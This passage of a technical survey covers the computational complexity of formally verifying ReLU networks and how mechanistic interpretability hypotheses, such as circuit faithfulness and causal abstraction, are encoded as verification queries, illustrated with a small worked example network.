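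The condition on the variables is necessary. For example, the formula "(X or X or X) and (not X or not X or not X)" is unsatisfiable and has n = 1. At x = ⅓ the reward is ⅙ and both penalties are 0, so y = ⅙, which is only ⅓ below n/2. Here, moving x by d lowers the penalty by 3d but the reward by only d. Sälzer and Lange do allow a variable to repeat within a clause, and the example formula in their 2021 version contains X₁ twice in one clause.

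Repeats of a variable within a clause are easy to remove before building the network. A clause that contains both a variable and its negation is always true, so it can be deleted. A clause with only two different literals, "A or B", becomes the pair "A or B or Z" and "A or B or not Z", where Z is a new variable. Whatever value Z has, the two clauses are both true exactly when "A or B" is true. A clause with only one different literal becomes four clauses with two new variables. So 3-SAT remains NP-complete when every clause has three different variables.

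Because of the gap, the output condition can use any threshold above n/2 − 1 and up to n/2, such as n/2 − ½, instead of requiring exactly n/2. Each of these thresholds separates the satisfiable formulas from the unsatisfiable ones. Even estimating the maximum of y to within less than ½ is therefore NP-hard. The gap will also be useful for circuits, where the definition of faithfulness allows a tolerance δ.

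### What noise in the weights changes

The networks in this reduction look artificial, with weights of exactly 1 and −1 and biases of exactly ½, and they may be hard to verify only because of these exact values. Soltanalian studies whether a little random noise would make verification easy, by adding independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias of a network and requiring an exact answer about the noisy network.

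A gap of 1 is too small for this purpose, since the combined effect of noise in thousands of weights can exceed it. The function y(x) doesn't provide a larger gap even when every assignment makes many clauses false. In an example also derived here, we list each of the eight clauses twice, so every corner makes two clauses false and has y = 3/2 − 2 = −½. But (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) still has no penalties, so y still reaches ½ and the gap is still 1. The gap doesn't grow because moving a variable shared by several false clauses reduces all their penalties at once but reduces only one reward.

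Soltanalian's network gets around this by giving each occurrence of a literal its own reward unit, so a variable that appears in many clauses also loses more reward when it moves away from 0 or 1. It uses four ReLUs per clause, all in one hidden layer. With these weights, rounding x to the nearest corner never lowers the output, and the maximum over the box is exactly

(m − u) / 3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. For the doubled set of eight clauses, m is 16 and u is 2, so the maximum is 14/3, compared with 16/3 for a satisfiable formula with 16 clauses. Soltanalian checked the identity on 18 random formulas with 4 to 7 variables, counting false clauses by brute force and maximising the network's output with a mixed-integer solver. The two agreed up to rounding error.

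The proof then uses a theorem, published by Johan Håstad in 2001, that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The maximum outputs for these two kinds of formula differ by at least m/30. This gap grows in proportion to the size of the network, and so does the expected total effect of the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, it changes the right answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). If an exact verifier took polynomial time on average over the noise for every starting network, randomised programs could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with only a small chance of error, which theorists generally assume to be impossible.

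This is good evidence that the hardness doesn't depend on a precise choice of weights. But the theorem is about the worst starting network, and Soltanalian says it does not show that trained networks are hard in general. The noise is also small compared with weights of around 1.

Soltanalian sketches an alternative to the 3-SAT argument that starts from Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. The network has one input per node and outputs the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges, using two ReLUs per edge. The output is convex in each input when the others are held fixed, so moving that input to at least one of 0 and 1 doesn't lower the output. Repeating this for each input leads to a corner, where every input is 0 or 1 and the output is the number of edges between the two groups. The two-unit network max(0, x₁ − x₂) +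 max(0, x₂ − x₁), whose four activation patterns we worked through earlier, is the case of a single edge. For a triangle the maximum is 2, because any division of three nodes into two groups leaves at least one edge inside a group.

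## Which restrictions make verification easy

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, but it takes polynomial time if the number of unstable ReLUs is bounded. Real networks may satisfy other restrictions, such as coarse weights, sparse connections or few inputs, but most of these leave verification NP-hard. Having few inputs makes verification tractable only if the network also has few layers.

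### Coarse weights and sparse connections

Rounding a trained network's weights to a few values, as engineers often do to save memory, doesn't make verification easy in the worst case. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is still NP-hard when every weight and bias must be −c, 0 or d, for any choice of positive fractions c and d.

Their proof again starts from 3-SAT, but the bool gadget needs a bias of ½, which may not be available. Its replacement computes

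d − c·max(0, −cx) − c·max(0, dx).

This is 0 only at x = 1/c, which now stands for "true", and at x = −d/c², which stands for "false". With c = 2 and d = 3, the truth values are ½ and −¾. Chains of units produce other constants. For example, a bias of d becomes c²d after passing through two connections of weight −c. Each variable also has a second input, which the output condition forces to equal −x. The network uses this input wherever the formula negates the variable.

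Many units in these chains output their sums without applying a ReLU. Replacing such a unit with a pair of ReLUs requires the negative of each of its weights, and the set {−c, 0, d} contains those negatives only if c = d. So verification is also hard for networks with weights −c, 0 and c whose hidden units are all ReLUs, though the paper does not state this. This argument doesn't settle the pure ReLU case when c ≠ d.

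Sälzer and Lange do not need the weight 0 if c = d. Their input region then requires each variable's two inputs to be x and −x, so a unit that gives both the weight c receives cx − cx = 0, as if it were connected to neither. In later layers, they add a copy of every unit and cancel unwanted connections by giving the unit and its copy the weights c and −c.

Sparse connections don't help either. Sälzer and Lange prove NP-hardness for pure ReLU networks in which each unit has at most two inputs with non-zero weights. The main change is to the "or" gadget, which had three inputs and now works in steps:

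max(0, 1 − max(0, max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) − x₃)).

The innermost maximum is 1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both 0. The next is 1 only if x₃ is also 0, and the outermost turns this 1 into a 0.

They also consider networks in which each ReLU has only one input, but units without a ReLU may add several numbers. Here the ReLUs only check that the inputs are bits, and the output condition requires the literals of each clause to sum to at least 1. The printed proof needs a small repair because it adds all the bool gadgets into one output and doesn't limit the inputs. An input of 3/2, which contributes ½, can therefore cancel an input of ½, which contributes −½. Giving each gadget its own output prevents this cancellation.

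Sälzer and Lange prove hardness for networks with coarse weights and for networks with sparse connections in separate theorems, but they do not prove it for networks that satisfy both restrictions.

### No biases and no limits on the input

The 3-SAT network with one hidden layer still relies on biases and on the box [0,1]ⁿ. In their 2024 paper, Froese and colleagues do without both. They start from Positive Cut, an NP-complete problem about a graph whose edges have integer weights, some of them negative. The question is whether some division of the nodes into two groups gives the edges between the groups a positive total weight. The network is the Max-Cut network described earlier, except that it multiplies the term for each edge by the edge's weight wᵢⱼ:

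f(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ · |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The input region is the whole space, and the unwanted condition is f(x) > 0.

If a positive cut exists, setting the inputs in one group to 1 and the others to 0 makes f equal to the weight of the cut. Conversely, if any input has f(x) > 0, a positive cut exists, even if the input's coordinates are not all 0 or 1. When we sort the coordinates from largest to smallest, each gap between neighbouring values divides the nodes into those above the gap and those below it, and |xᵢ − xⱼ| is the sum of the gaps that separate i from j. Therefore f(x) is the sum, over all gaps, of the size of the gap times the weight of its cut. If f(x) is positive, at least one of these cuts must have a positive weight.

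Suppose a triangle has nodes a, b and c, where the edge ab has weight 3 and the other two edges have weight −2. On the input (5, 2, 1), the network outputs 3 × 3 − 2 × 4 − 2 × 1 = −1. The gap of 3 between the values at a and b corresponds to the cut that separates a from the rest, which has weight 3 − 2 = 1. The gap of 1 between the values at b and c corresponds to the cut that separates c from the rest, which has weight −2 − 2 = −4. Multiplying each cut's weight by its gap and adding the results gives the same output, 3 × 1 + 1 × (−4) = −1. This input is not a counterexample, but (1, 0, 0), which represents the first cut, is one because its output is 1.

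Froese and colleagues describe hardness for one hidden layer and one output as an open question before their paper, although Sälzer and Lange's 2022 network already has this shape. Their paper adds that neither the biases nor the input region causes the hardness. They then extend the result to any fixed region that contains a ball, however small. Since f has no biases, halving an input halves the output, so a counterexample can be shrunk to fit into the ball while its output stays positive. Adding biases moves the centre of the construction from 0 to the centre of the ball.

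This result is consistent with the earlier observation that one linear program is enough for a small ball around a data point. That observation assumed that no unit's sum is exactly 0 at the data point, whereas in this construction every hidden unit's sum is exactly 0 at the centre. The result therefore has little bearing on very small balls around typical data points.

If every weight after the first hidden layer is at least 0, it is easy to check whether the output can fall to some threshold t or below. We can replace each equation y = max(0, z) with the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z and minimise the output with a single linear program. The inequalities let y be too large, but this can never lower the output, so the minimum is correct. Even with this restriction, checking whether the output can rise to t remains NP-hard, because the Max-Cut network that Soltanalian describes has only positive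 weights after its hidden layer. (This comparison is derived here.)

### Few inputs and few layers

In the reductions from 3-SAT and Positive Cut, the number of inputs grows with the size of the problem. A network with many units but only two or three inputs is easier to verify because most of its activation patterns can't occur.

With two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive along a line in the plane. The number of regions into which n lines divide the plane is at most

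1 + n + n(n − 1)/2.

In a ReLU network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each hidden unit switches on or off along a line in the input plane. The lines from 300 units divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions, each with one activation pattern, whereas the number of conceivable patterns is 2³⁰⁰. With d inputs, the lines become hyperplanes, and the number of regions for n units grows at most like nᵈ. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry use this bound to verify networks with one hidden layer. Their algorithm lists the regions and solves linear programs on each, which takes polynomial time in the number of units if the number of inputs is fixed. They prove the same for two-level lattice networks, which compute a maximum of minimums of linear functions. Lattice networks can represent every piecewise linear function, but Ferlez and Shoukry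 point out that converting a deep network into one can make it exponentially larger.

The method also works for deeper networks. Within one region of the first layer, the sums in the second layer are linear functions of the input, so the second layer's units cut the region along at most n hyperplanes. Each further layer multiplies the bound on the number of regions by about nᵈ. For two inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units each, the bound is 1,276², or about 1.6 million. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general algorithm whose running time is n to the power (number of hidden layers × d), times a polynomial in the length of the instance. This is polynomial if the number of layers and the number of inputs are both fixed, but it can still be far too slow. With five inputs and six hidden layers of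 50 units each, the bound on the number of regions is about 2 × 10³⁸.

The algorithm can still help with a network that has many inputs if the region being checked is low-dimensional. On the line segment between two images, for example, a single number specifies each point, so the network effectively has one input. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units then has at most 1,001 linear pieces on the segment, no matter how many pixels the images have. Checking these pieces proves a property only for inputs on the segment.

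### Whether the dimension can leave the exponent

For an instance of size n, an algorithm with running time 2ᵈ × n would be much more useful than one with running time nᵈ. If n = 1,000 and d = 10, the first number is about a million and the second is 10³⁰. A problem is called fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm of the first kind, whose running time may grow quickly with d but doesn't have d in the exponent of n. Froese and colleagues showed in 2024 that testing whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output is fixed-parameter tractable, with an algorithm that takes (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial in n. They left open whether verification is too.

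In a 2025 paper, Froese and colleagues prove that verifying a network with one hidden layer is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, d. This is evidence that no fixed-parameter algorithm exists for d, much as NP-hardness is evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. They also prove a lower bound that relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held assumption that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. If the hypothesis is true, the exponent of the running time must grow in proportion to d for any fixed number of layers, so listing the network's linear regions is close to the best possible method in the worst case.

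The reduction starts from a graph whose nodes have k colours. The question is whether the graph contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. The network has only k inputs, so the graph can grow while the number of inputs stays the same. Each node receives a whole number, and input number c selects a node of colour c by being equal to that node's number. Three ReLUs can produce a narrow spike of height 1 at a given number ω:

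8·max(0, x − ω + ⅛) − 16·max(0, x − ω) + 8·max(0, x − ω − ⅛).

One spike per node rewards inputs that select a node. The network must also reward pairs of nodes that have an edge between them, but each unit in the first hidden layer receives only a weighted sum of the inputs, not their separate values. Froese and colleagues therefore choose the nodes' numbers so that all sums of two numbers differ, as in 1, 2, 4, 8. The sum then identifies the pair, so the network can reward each edge with a spike at the sum of its two nodes' numbers.

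For example, suppose the red nodes are numbered 1 and 2 and the blue nodes 4 and 8, with edges between 1 and 8 and between 2 and 4. The edge spikes are at the sums 9 and 6. The input (1, 8) receives three rewards, two for selecting nodes and one for the edge. The input (1, 4) sums to 5, so it receives only the two node rewards. The construction would fail with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, because 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are equal.

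The output reaches k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph has k nodes that are all connected to each other, and otherwise stays at least 1 below this value. The construction uses three hidden units for each node and each edge.

### When the depth may grow

Even with few inputs, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers. For example, the function 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0,1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. Each repeated application doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph. After 30 applications, which take 60 ReLUs, the graph has over a billion pieces.

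*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* uses the same effect to prove that verification is NP-complete for networks with a single input x between 0 and 1 and four units per layer, if the number of layers may grow. As in the reduction described earlier, the input's base-4 digits store the assignment, and each digit is 1 or 3. Using only these two digits leaves gaps between the valid inputs, across which the network's output can change gradually. Binary digits would not work, because the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = ½ and a ReLU network can't compute a function that jumps.

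A verifier may still select an input inside a gap, so the network has to detect such inputs. The paper constructs a function with two units per layer that, after n applications, is 0 only very close to the 2ⁿ valid inputs. The fourth unit in each layer carries the result past the layers that evaluate the clauses. The clause layers can magnify a small error by a factor exponential in the number of clauses times the number of variables, so the check must keep invalid inputs clearly apart from valid ones, and it does this using weights with only polynomially many digits.

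With one unit per layer, verification takes polynomial time. The network's output is monotonic in its input, so the network can't fold the interval, and each layer adds at most one corner to the graph. The complexity for widths 2 and 3 is an open question. For inputs in a four-dimensional cube, Bournez and colleagues prove NP-completeness at width 4 by a different method, using a network that simulates a Turing machine.

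The 2025 paper by Froese and colleagues also proves NP-hardness for networks with a single input and a growing number of layers. It shows that even when the number of inputs is fixed, the exponent in the running time must depend on the number of layers, again assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

### Approximate answers

Froese and colleagues prove that even approximating a network's maximum output is NP-hard, for every approximation factor. The Positive Cut network shows why. On the box [0,1]ⁿ, its maximum is at least 1 if a positive cut exists, because the edge weights are whole numbers, and exactly 0 otherwise. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of a million would be positive in the first case and 0 in the second, so it would solve Positive Cut.

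The problem is still hard if we allow a constant error instead of a constant factor. We saw this for one hidden layer, where the gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas was 1. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* proves a similar result for the smallest output of networks of width 4.

Verification can also involve bounding the smallest change to an input that makes the network give a wrong answer. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks (2018)*, by Weng and colleagues, measures a change by the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. Suppose a program computes a lower bound r on the smallest change r₀. Weng and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can guarantee that r₀/r stays below (1 − o(1)) ln n for every network with n units, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to 0 as n grows. For 10,000 units, ln n is only about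 9, so this doesn't rule out bounds within a factor of 10 or 20 of r₀.

Robustness tools can also use the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. If two scores differ by 2 and their difference has a Lipschitz constant of 4, no input change smaller than 0.5 can reverse their order. If a tool overestimates the constant as 400, it can guarantee this only for changes smaller than 0.005. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks (2020)* shows that such overestimates can be hard to avoid. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, the worst-case approximation factor of any polynomial-time algorithm must grow almost in proportion to the length of the network's description.

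Even so, a program can compute a bound that is always valid and often close to the true value, but with no guarantee of how close it will be on a particular network.

### Transformers and quantised networks

The attention layers of a transformer use the softmax function, which turns numbers x₁, …, xₙ into the fractions e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ)). This function isn't piecewise linear, so fixing an activation pattern no longer reduces verification to a linear program. Verification is still NP-hard for transformers that contain ReLU layers and no normalisation layers, because setting the attention weights to zero leaves an ordinary ReLU network. (This argument and the one about quantised networks below are derived here.) That argument doesn't show that verification is in NP. Even for tanh, a smooth function that each unit applies to its own sum, Bournez and colleagues note that it is unclear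 whether any program can answer every exact query. They therefore study a version with a tolerance δ. The answer must be "yes" if some output comes within δ of the unwanted set and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is allowed. This version is NP-complete at width 6 for tanh, GELU and many other smooth activation functions, but the result doesn't cover softmax attention.

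In a quantised network, every number has a fixed number of bits. This removes the earlier difficulty with the length of a counterexample, so verification is in NP whenever the network runs in polynomial time. It is still NP-hard, even with two bits per number. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the network can output max(0, 1 − sⱼ) for each clause j, where sⱼ is again the sum of the clause's literals, and the output condition can require all these outputs to be 0. Every weight, bias and partial sum then lies between −2 and 1, which two bits can represent.

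| Restriction or question | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded number of ReLUs | polynomial | Sälzer and Lange |
| Weights and biases −c, 0, d | NP-complete | Sälzer and Lange |
| At most two inputs per unit | NP-complete | Sälzer and Lange |
| One hidden layer, no biases, unlimited inputs | NP-complete | Froese and colleagues, 2024 |
| No negative weights after the first hidden layer | polynomial for "output at most t", NP-complete for "output at least t" | derived here |
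| Fixed number of inputs and layers | polynomial, but both numbers stay in the exponent | Froese and colleagues, 2025 |
| One input, width 1, any depth | polynomial | *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* |
| One input, width 2 or 3, any depth | open | *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* |
| One input, width 4, any depth | NP-complete | *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* |
| Largest output within any constant factor | NP-hard | Froese and colleagues, 2025 |
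| Smallest adversarial change within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n | not polynomial unless P = NP | Weng and colleagues |
| Smooth activations, width 6, with a tolerance | NP-complete | Bournez and colleagues |
| Quantised networks | NP-complete | derived here |

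## Writing a mechanistic hypothesis as a verification query

A mechanistic hypothesis usually starts as an English sentence, such as "these units compute the answer" or "the network picks the larger number". Someone has to translate it into a network, an input region and a condition that describes the unwanted outputs before a verifier can test it. Most such hypotheses are about all inputs, so the verifier searches for an input on which the hypothesis fails.

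A made-up network with two inputs and four ReLUs will serve for every kind of claim below:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂)
- h₃ = max(0, x₁)
- h₄ = max(0, x₁ − 0.1)

Its output is f = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − h₄. On the unit square, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, h₁ + h₂ is the larger input, because h₂ equals x₂ and h₁ adds any amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂. The other two units add a small error, h₃ − h₄, which equals x₁ until x₁ reaches 0.1 and stays at 0.1 after that. On (1, 0), for example, the output is 1 + 0 + 1 − 0.9 = 1.1.

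### A circuit with fixed patches

Take first the claim that h₁ and h₂ do the work. It means that the circuit C is faithful on a domain Z within a tolerance δ, which Hadad and colleagues call input-robustness. With the list α of fixed patch values written out, the condition is

‖f_C(z | α) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z.

This compares two functions, whereas a verifier expects one network. Hadad and colleagues get around this with a siamese encoding, which combines the network and the circuit as follows:

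1. Keep the full network as it is.
2. Add a copy of every unit in the circuit, and let the copies read the same inputs as the originals.
3. Wherever a copy would read a unit outside the circuit, use that unit's value in α instead. A weight times a constant is a constant, so this only changes the copy's bias.
4. Output the results of both branches side by side. A network with 10 outputs becomes one with 20.
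5. Use Z as the input region, and "the two results differ by more than δ" as the unwanted condition.

In the example, the copies are k₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and k₂ = max(0, x₂). With zero-patching, the second branch outputs g = k₁ + k₂, and the unwanted condition is f − g > δ or g − f > δ. One can run a separate query for each half of the "or".

The combined network has six ReLUs. In general, each unit in the circuit appears twice and each remaining unit once, so the number of ReLUs at most doubles. The branches run in parallel, so the number of layers stays the same. Every unit still applies max(0, ·) to a weighted sum, which makes the result an ordinary ReLU network that existing verifiers can check.

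The copies are redundant in this example because k₁ always equals h₁ and k₂ always equals h₂, so they cancel in f − g and leave h₃ − h₄. In a deeper network, however, a circuit unit in the second layer may take input from a patched unit in the first. Its value in the circuit then differs from its value in the full network, so it needs its own copy.

Under zero-patching, h₃ − h₄ has a maximum of 0.1, so the claim is true on the unit square for δ = 0.1 and false for δ = 0.05, with (1, 0) as a counterexample. If the researcher instead mean-patches over the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), the averages are 0.5 for h₃ and 0.45 for h₄, so the patch adds a constant 0.05 to the circuit's output. The error is then at most 0.05, and the claim is true for δ = 0.05 as well.

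If the network has several outputs, the researcher also has to choose which differences count. For image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues mainly compare the score of the correct class, which is a fairly weak requirement. If the network gives the correct class a score of 5 and another class 3, while the circuit gives them 4.5 and 6, the correct class's score has changed by only 0.5, but the circuit picks the wrong class. As alternatives, they also try limiting the change in every score or requiring the winning class to stay ahead of the runner-up.

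### Patches that the network can produce

No input produces the mean patch's combination of h₃ = 0.5 and h₄ = 0.45 above, because h₃ = 0.5 requires x₁ = 0.5, and then h₄ is 0.4. Zero-patching has a similar problem near the input (0.5, 0.5), where neither unit is ever 0. So an error under either patch might come from the patch rather than the circuit.

The second definition by Hadad and colleagues therefore uses only activations that the network can reach. Run the full network on every input in Z and record, each time, the activations of all the units outside C. Call the resulting set H(Z). The circuit is patching-robust if, for each reference input r in a chosen finite list,

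‖f_C(r | α) − f(r)‖ ≤ δ for every α in H(Z).

Here the patch varies while the circuit's input stays fixed, which is the reverse of the first definition.

H(Z) can have a very complicated shape, and it would be hard to describe to a verifier directly. The encoding avoids having to describe it by letting a network generate it:

1. Take a full copy of the network, the patching branch, and feed it a variable input z from Z.
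2. Add a copy of the circuit, and feed it the reference input r.
3. Wherever the circuit would read a unit outside C, connect it to that unit in the patching branch, with the original weight.
4. Compare the circuit's output with f(r), a constant that one can compute in advance.

The combined network takes 2n inputs instead of n, but half of them are fixed. In practice, Hadad and colleagues let the fixed half vary by 0.00001 to keep the verifier numerically stable. The new connections run from each unit to the units that would have received its output anyway, so they create no loops. The result is again a ReLU network with at most twice as many ReLUs.

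Replacing the patching branch with a separate range for each outside unit can overstate the error, because it allows combinations of values that no input in Z produces. In the example, let Z be the inputs within 0.1 of (0.5, 0.5) in each coordinate, and let (0.5, 0.5) be the reference input. Then h₃ ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and h₄ from 0.3 to 0.5. If they vary separately, h₃ − h₄ can be anything from −0.1 to 0.3, which gives errors of up to 0.2. But both units depend on the same x₁, and their difference is exactly 0.1 for every input in Z, so the error over reachable patches is 0.

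On this same region, zero-patching gives an error of 0.1 everywhere. So the circuit can be patching-robust with no error at all and still fail the first definition with δ = 0.05. The reverse also happens. With the mean patch, the circuit passes the first definition on the whole unit square for δ = 0.05. It fails the second one there, because on the reference input (0, 0) the patch values from x₁ = 1 add 0.1 to an output that should be 0. Neither property implies the other. (These comparisons are derived here.)

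A researcher who wants both can let the input and the patch vary together:

‖f_C(z | α) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z and every α in H(Z′).

Here the patches come from a second domain Z′, which may be larger than Z. Hadad and colleagues encode this with three branches. The patching branch runs on an input from Z′, and the full network and the circuit run on the same input from Z. This at most triples the number of ReLUs.

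### An algorithm for the output

"The network returns the larger of its two inputs" is a claim of another kind, since it compares the network with a program that somebody wrote down. If P is the program, the claim is

|f(x) − P(x)| ≤ δ for every x in Z.

In the example, P(x) = max(x₁, x₂), and the claim is true on the unit square for δ = 0.1. One can encode the claim by putting the program P in the second branch. A small ReLU network can compute P exactly, because max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). ReLU networks can also compute sorting and absolute values exactly, but not the product of two inputs, because it isn't piecewise linear.

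Programs that jump cause a different problem. Suppose the hypothesis is that some ReLU network outputs 1 if x₁ > x₂ and 0 otherwise. Since no ReLU network can compute a function that jumps, there will always be a counterexample close to the line x₁ = x₂ if δ is below ½. The researcher could leave a thin strip around the line out of the domain, or compare decisions instead of numbers. (The last two points are derived here.)

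*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) compares decisions. In one task, a language model must close a quotation with either a single or a double quotation mark. The claim is that the circuit and a short symbolic program choose the same mark on every prompt in a domain D. The solver is given the negation, that they choose differently on some prompt in D. The query compares only the scores of the two marks, so a proof leaves open whether the model would prefer a third token to both.

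### Swapping internal values

Agreement on outputs doesn't show that the network works in the same way as the program. Here are two programs for the larger of two numbers:

- First program: compute D = max(0, x₁ − x₂), then return x₂ + D.
- Second program: compute E = max(0, x₂ − x₁), then return x₁ + E.

If two programs return the same answer on every input, no claim about outputs can tell them apart. We can instead change an intermediate value in the network and check whether the network responds as each program predicts.

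This is the idea behind causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The paper describes both the network and the program as causal models, which are sets of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. The network has many variables and the program has few, and the hypothesis includes an alignment that states which units correspond to each of the program's variables.

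The basic test is an interchange intervention. Run the network on a source input s and note the value of the aligned unit. Then run it on a base input b, but replace the unit's value with the one from s. Do the same with the aligned variable in the program, and compare the two outputs. For h₁ and D, the claim is

|f(b with h₁ set to h₁(s)) − P(b with D set to D(s))| ≤ δ for every b and s in Z.

After the swap, the network returns h₁(s) + b₂ + h₃(b) − h₄(b), and the first program returns D(s) + b₂. Since h₁ and D are the same function, the outputs differ by at most 0.1 for all pairs in the unit square, so the claim is true for δ = 0.1. The claim is false if we instead align h₁ with E in the second program. For b = (1, 0) and s = (0, 1), the network returns 0.1, while the program returns 1 + 1 = 2. Aligning E with any of the other three units also fails, although this pair is not a counterexample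 for h₂ or h₄.

The siamese encoding for reachable patches needs only small changes here. One copy of the network runs on the source input, another runs on the base input, and the aligned unit's value passes from the first copy to the second. Both inputs now vary, and an additional branch computes the program's prediction. This step is derived, not taken from a paper.

Papers differ on which inputs and interventions this kind of claim must cover. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) states the condition for all pairs of base and source inputs. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines it over every input and every intervention on the network's units, and uses swaps to estimate how nearly a network meets that definition. In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs and report interchange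 intervention accuracy, the fraction of pairs on which the network and program agree. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) calls this a graded measure of faithfulness, and *PLOT* (2026) cautions that a high score on the sampled pairs doesn't by itself establish an exact abstraction.

The alignment has to be part of the hypothesis. If the researcher may pick it afterwards, the claim changes from "for all b and s" to "there is an alignment such that, for all b and s", which is much easier to satisfy. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a result that, under mild assumptions, any circuit counts as an implementation of the proposed algorithm if every possible alignment is allowed. So a proof that *some* alignment works may show very little unless the allowed alignments are limited.

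Geiger and colleagues point out that circuit claims fit into the same framework. If the units outside a circuit don't matter, then swapping in other values for them should change nothing.

### When a unit fires

Many hypotheses concern a single unit, such as "this unit fires only when the image contains a curve". For a unit h and a condition Q on the input, the claim is

if h(x) > 0, then Q(x) holds, for every x in Z.

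A counterexample is an input on which the unit fires although Q is false. The query therefore adds "not Q" to the input region, treats h as the network's output, and makes "h > 0" the unwanted condition. If only strong activations matter, a higher threshold can replace 0. (This translation is derived here.)

One hypothesis is that h₁ fires only when x₁ is positive. On the unit square, adding the constraint x₁ ≤ 0 leaves only points where x₁ = 0. At those points h₁ = max(0, −x₂) = 0, so the hypothesis is true. The converse, that h₁ fires *whenever* x₁ is positive, is false, for example at (0.5, 0.7), where h₁ = 0. People who say that a unit "detects" something often seem to mean both claims.

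The hard part is usually writing a formula for Q. "x₁ is positive" is a linear inequality, but nobody has a formula for "the image contains a curve". A second network trained to recognise curves could serve as the definition, but then the proof would only show that the two networks agree, and the second may be wrong about curves. Without such a definition, the claim can only be checked on images that people have labelled.

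Some hypotheses are not about all inputs in the first place. Somani's notion of edge necessity requires that, for each connection in a circuit, there is at least one input on which deleting the connection changes the decision. Here one input is enough to *prove* the claim for a connection, and refuting it means ruling out every input. In the example, deleting h₁ lowers the output on (1, 0) from 1.1 to 0.1, which settles that h₁ matters somewhere. (Whether a smaller circuit would do is a different and harder question.)

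### What "all inputs" can mean

All the formulas above contain a domain, which the English versions usually leave out. The widest domain is all real vectors, which is too broad for many hypotheses. For example, nobody expects an explanation of an image classifier to cover pixels with negative brightness. A box, which limits each input to a fixed range, is more sensible. If every pixel lies between 0 and 1, the box contains every possible image, though nearly all of them are noise that no camera would produce.

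Hadad and colleagues use small balls, in which each pixel may change by at most ε, and these stay closer to realistic inputs. They say that a very small ε gives trivial circuits and a large one takes the inputs too far from the data. Among circuits they found by sampling on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, 46% were faithful throughout the balls for ε = 0.005 and none were for ε = 0.05. Even a proof for every ball doesn't cover the inputs between the balls.

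Language models take strings of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so their domains are sets of strings. Sun and Toneva define a task as a chosen set of strings and require a circuit or an interpretation to be faithful only on that set. A natural choice is all strings up to some length, which is finite but quickly becomes huge as the length grows. Somani's smallest model has a vocabulary of only 32 tokens, but that still gives about 10¹⁵ strings of length 10.

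Somani's larger experiment instead uses a declared list of 1,280 prompts, and its claims about a modified model roughly the size of GPT-2 cover only those prompts. As Somani acknowledges, a list this short can be checked by running the circuit on every prompt and comparing decisions. A solver becomes useful when the claim also covers a continuous range, such as all small changes to the activations just before the output. Somani also records a counterexample outside the list, from an older set of synthetic inputs of at most three tokens. The proof is still valid for the list, but it doesn't extend to closing quotations in general.

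The table shows how the answers for the example network depend on these choices.

| Hypothesis | Domain | Patch | δ | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ do the work | unit square | zero | 0.1 | yes |
| h₁ and h₂ do the work | unit square | zero | 0.05 | no: (1, 0) |
| h₁ and h₂ do the work | unit square | mean | 0.05 | yes |
| h₁ and h₂ do the work | within 0.02 of (0.02, 0.5) | zero | 0.05 | yes |
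| h₁ and h₂ do the work | all real vectors | zero | 0.1 | yes |
| f is the larger input | unit square | – | 0.1 | yes |
| f is the larger input | all real vectors | – | 0.1 | no: (−1, −1) |
| h₁ fires only if x₁ > 0 | unit square | – | – | yes |
| h₁ fires only if x₁ > 0 | all real vectors | – | – | no: (−½, −1) |

On (−1, −1), all four units are 0, so the network outputs 0 even though the larger input is −1. The circuit also outputs 0, so it is still faithful to the network, although the network does not do what the researcher thought on this input.

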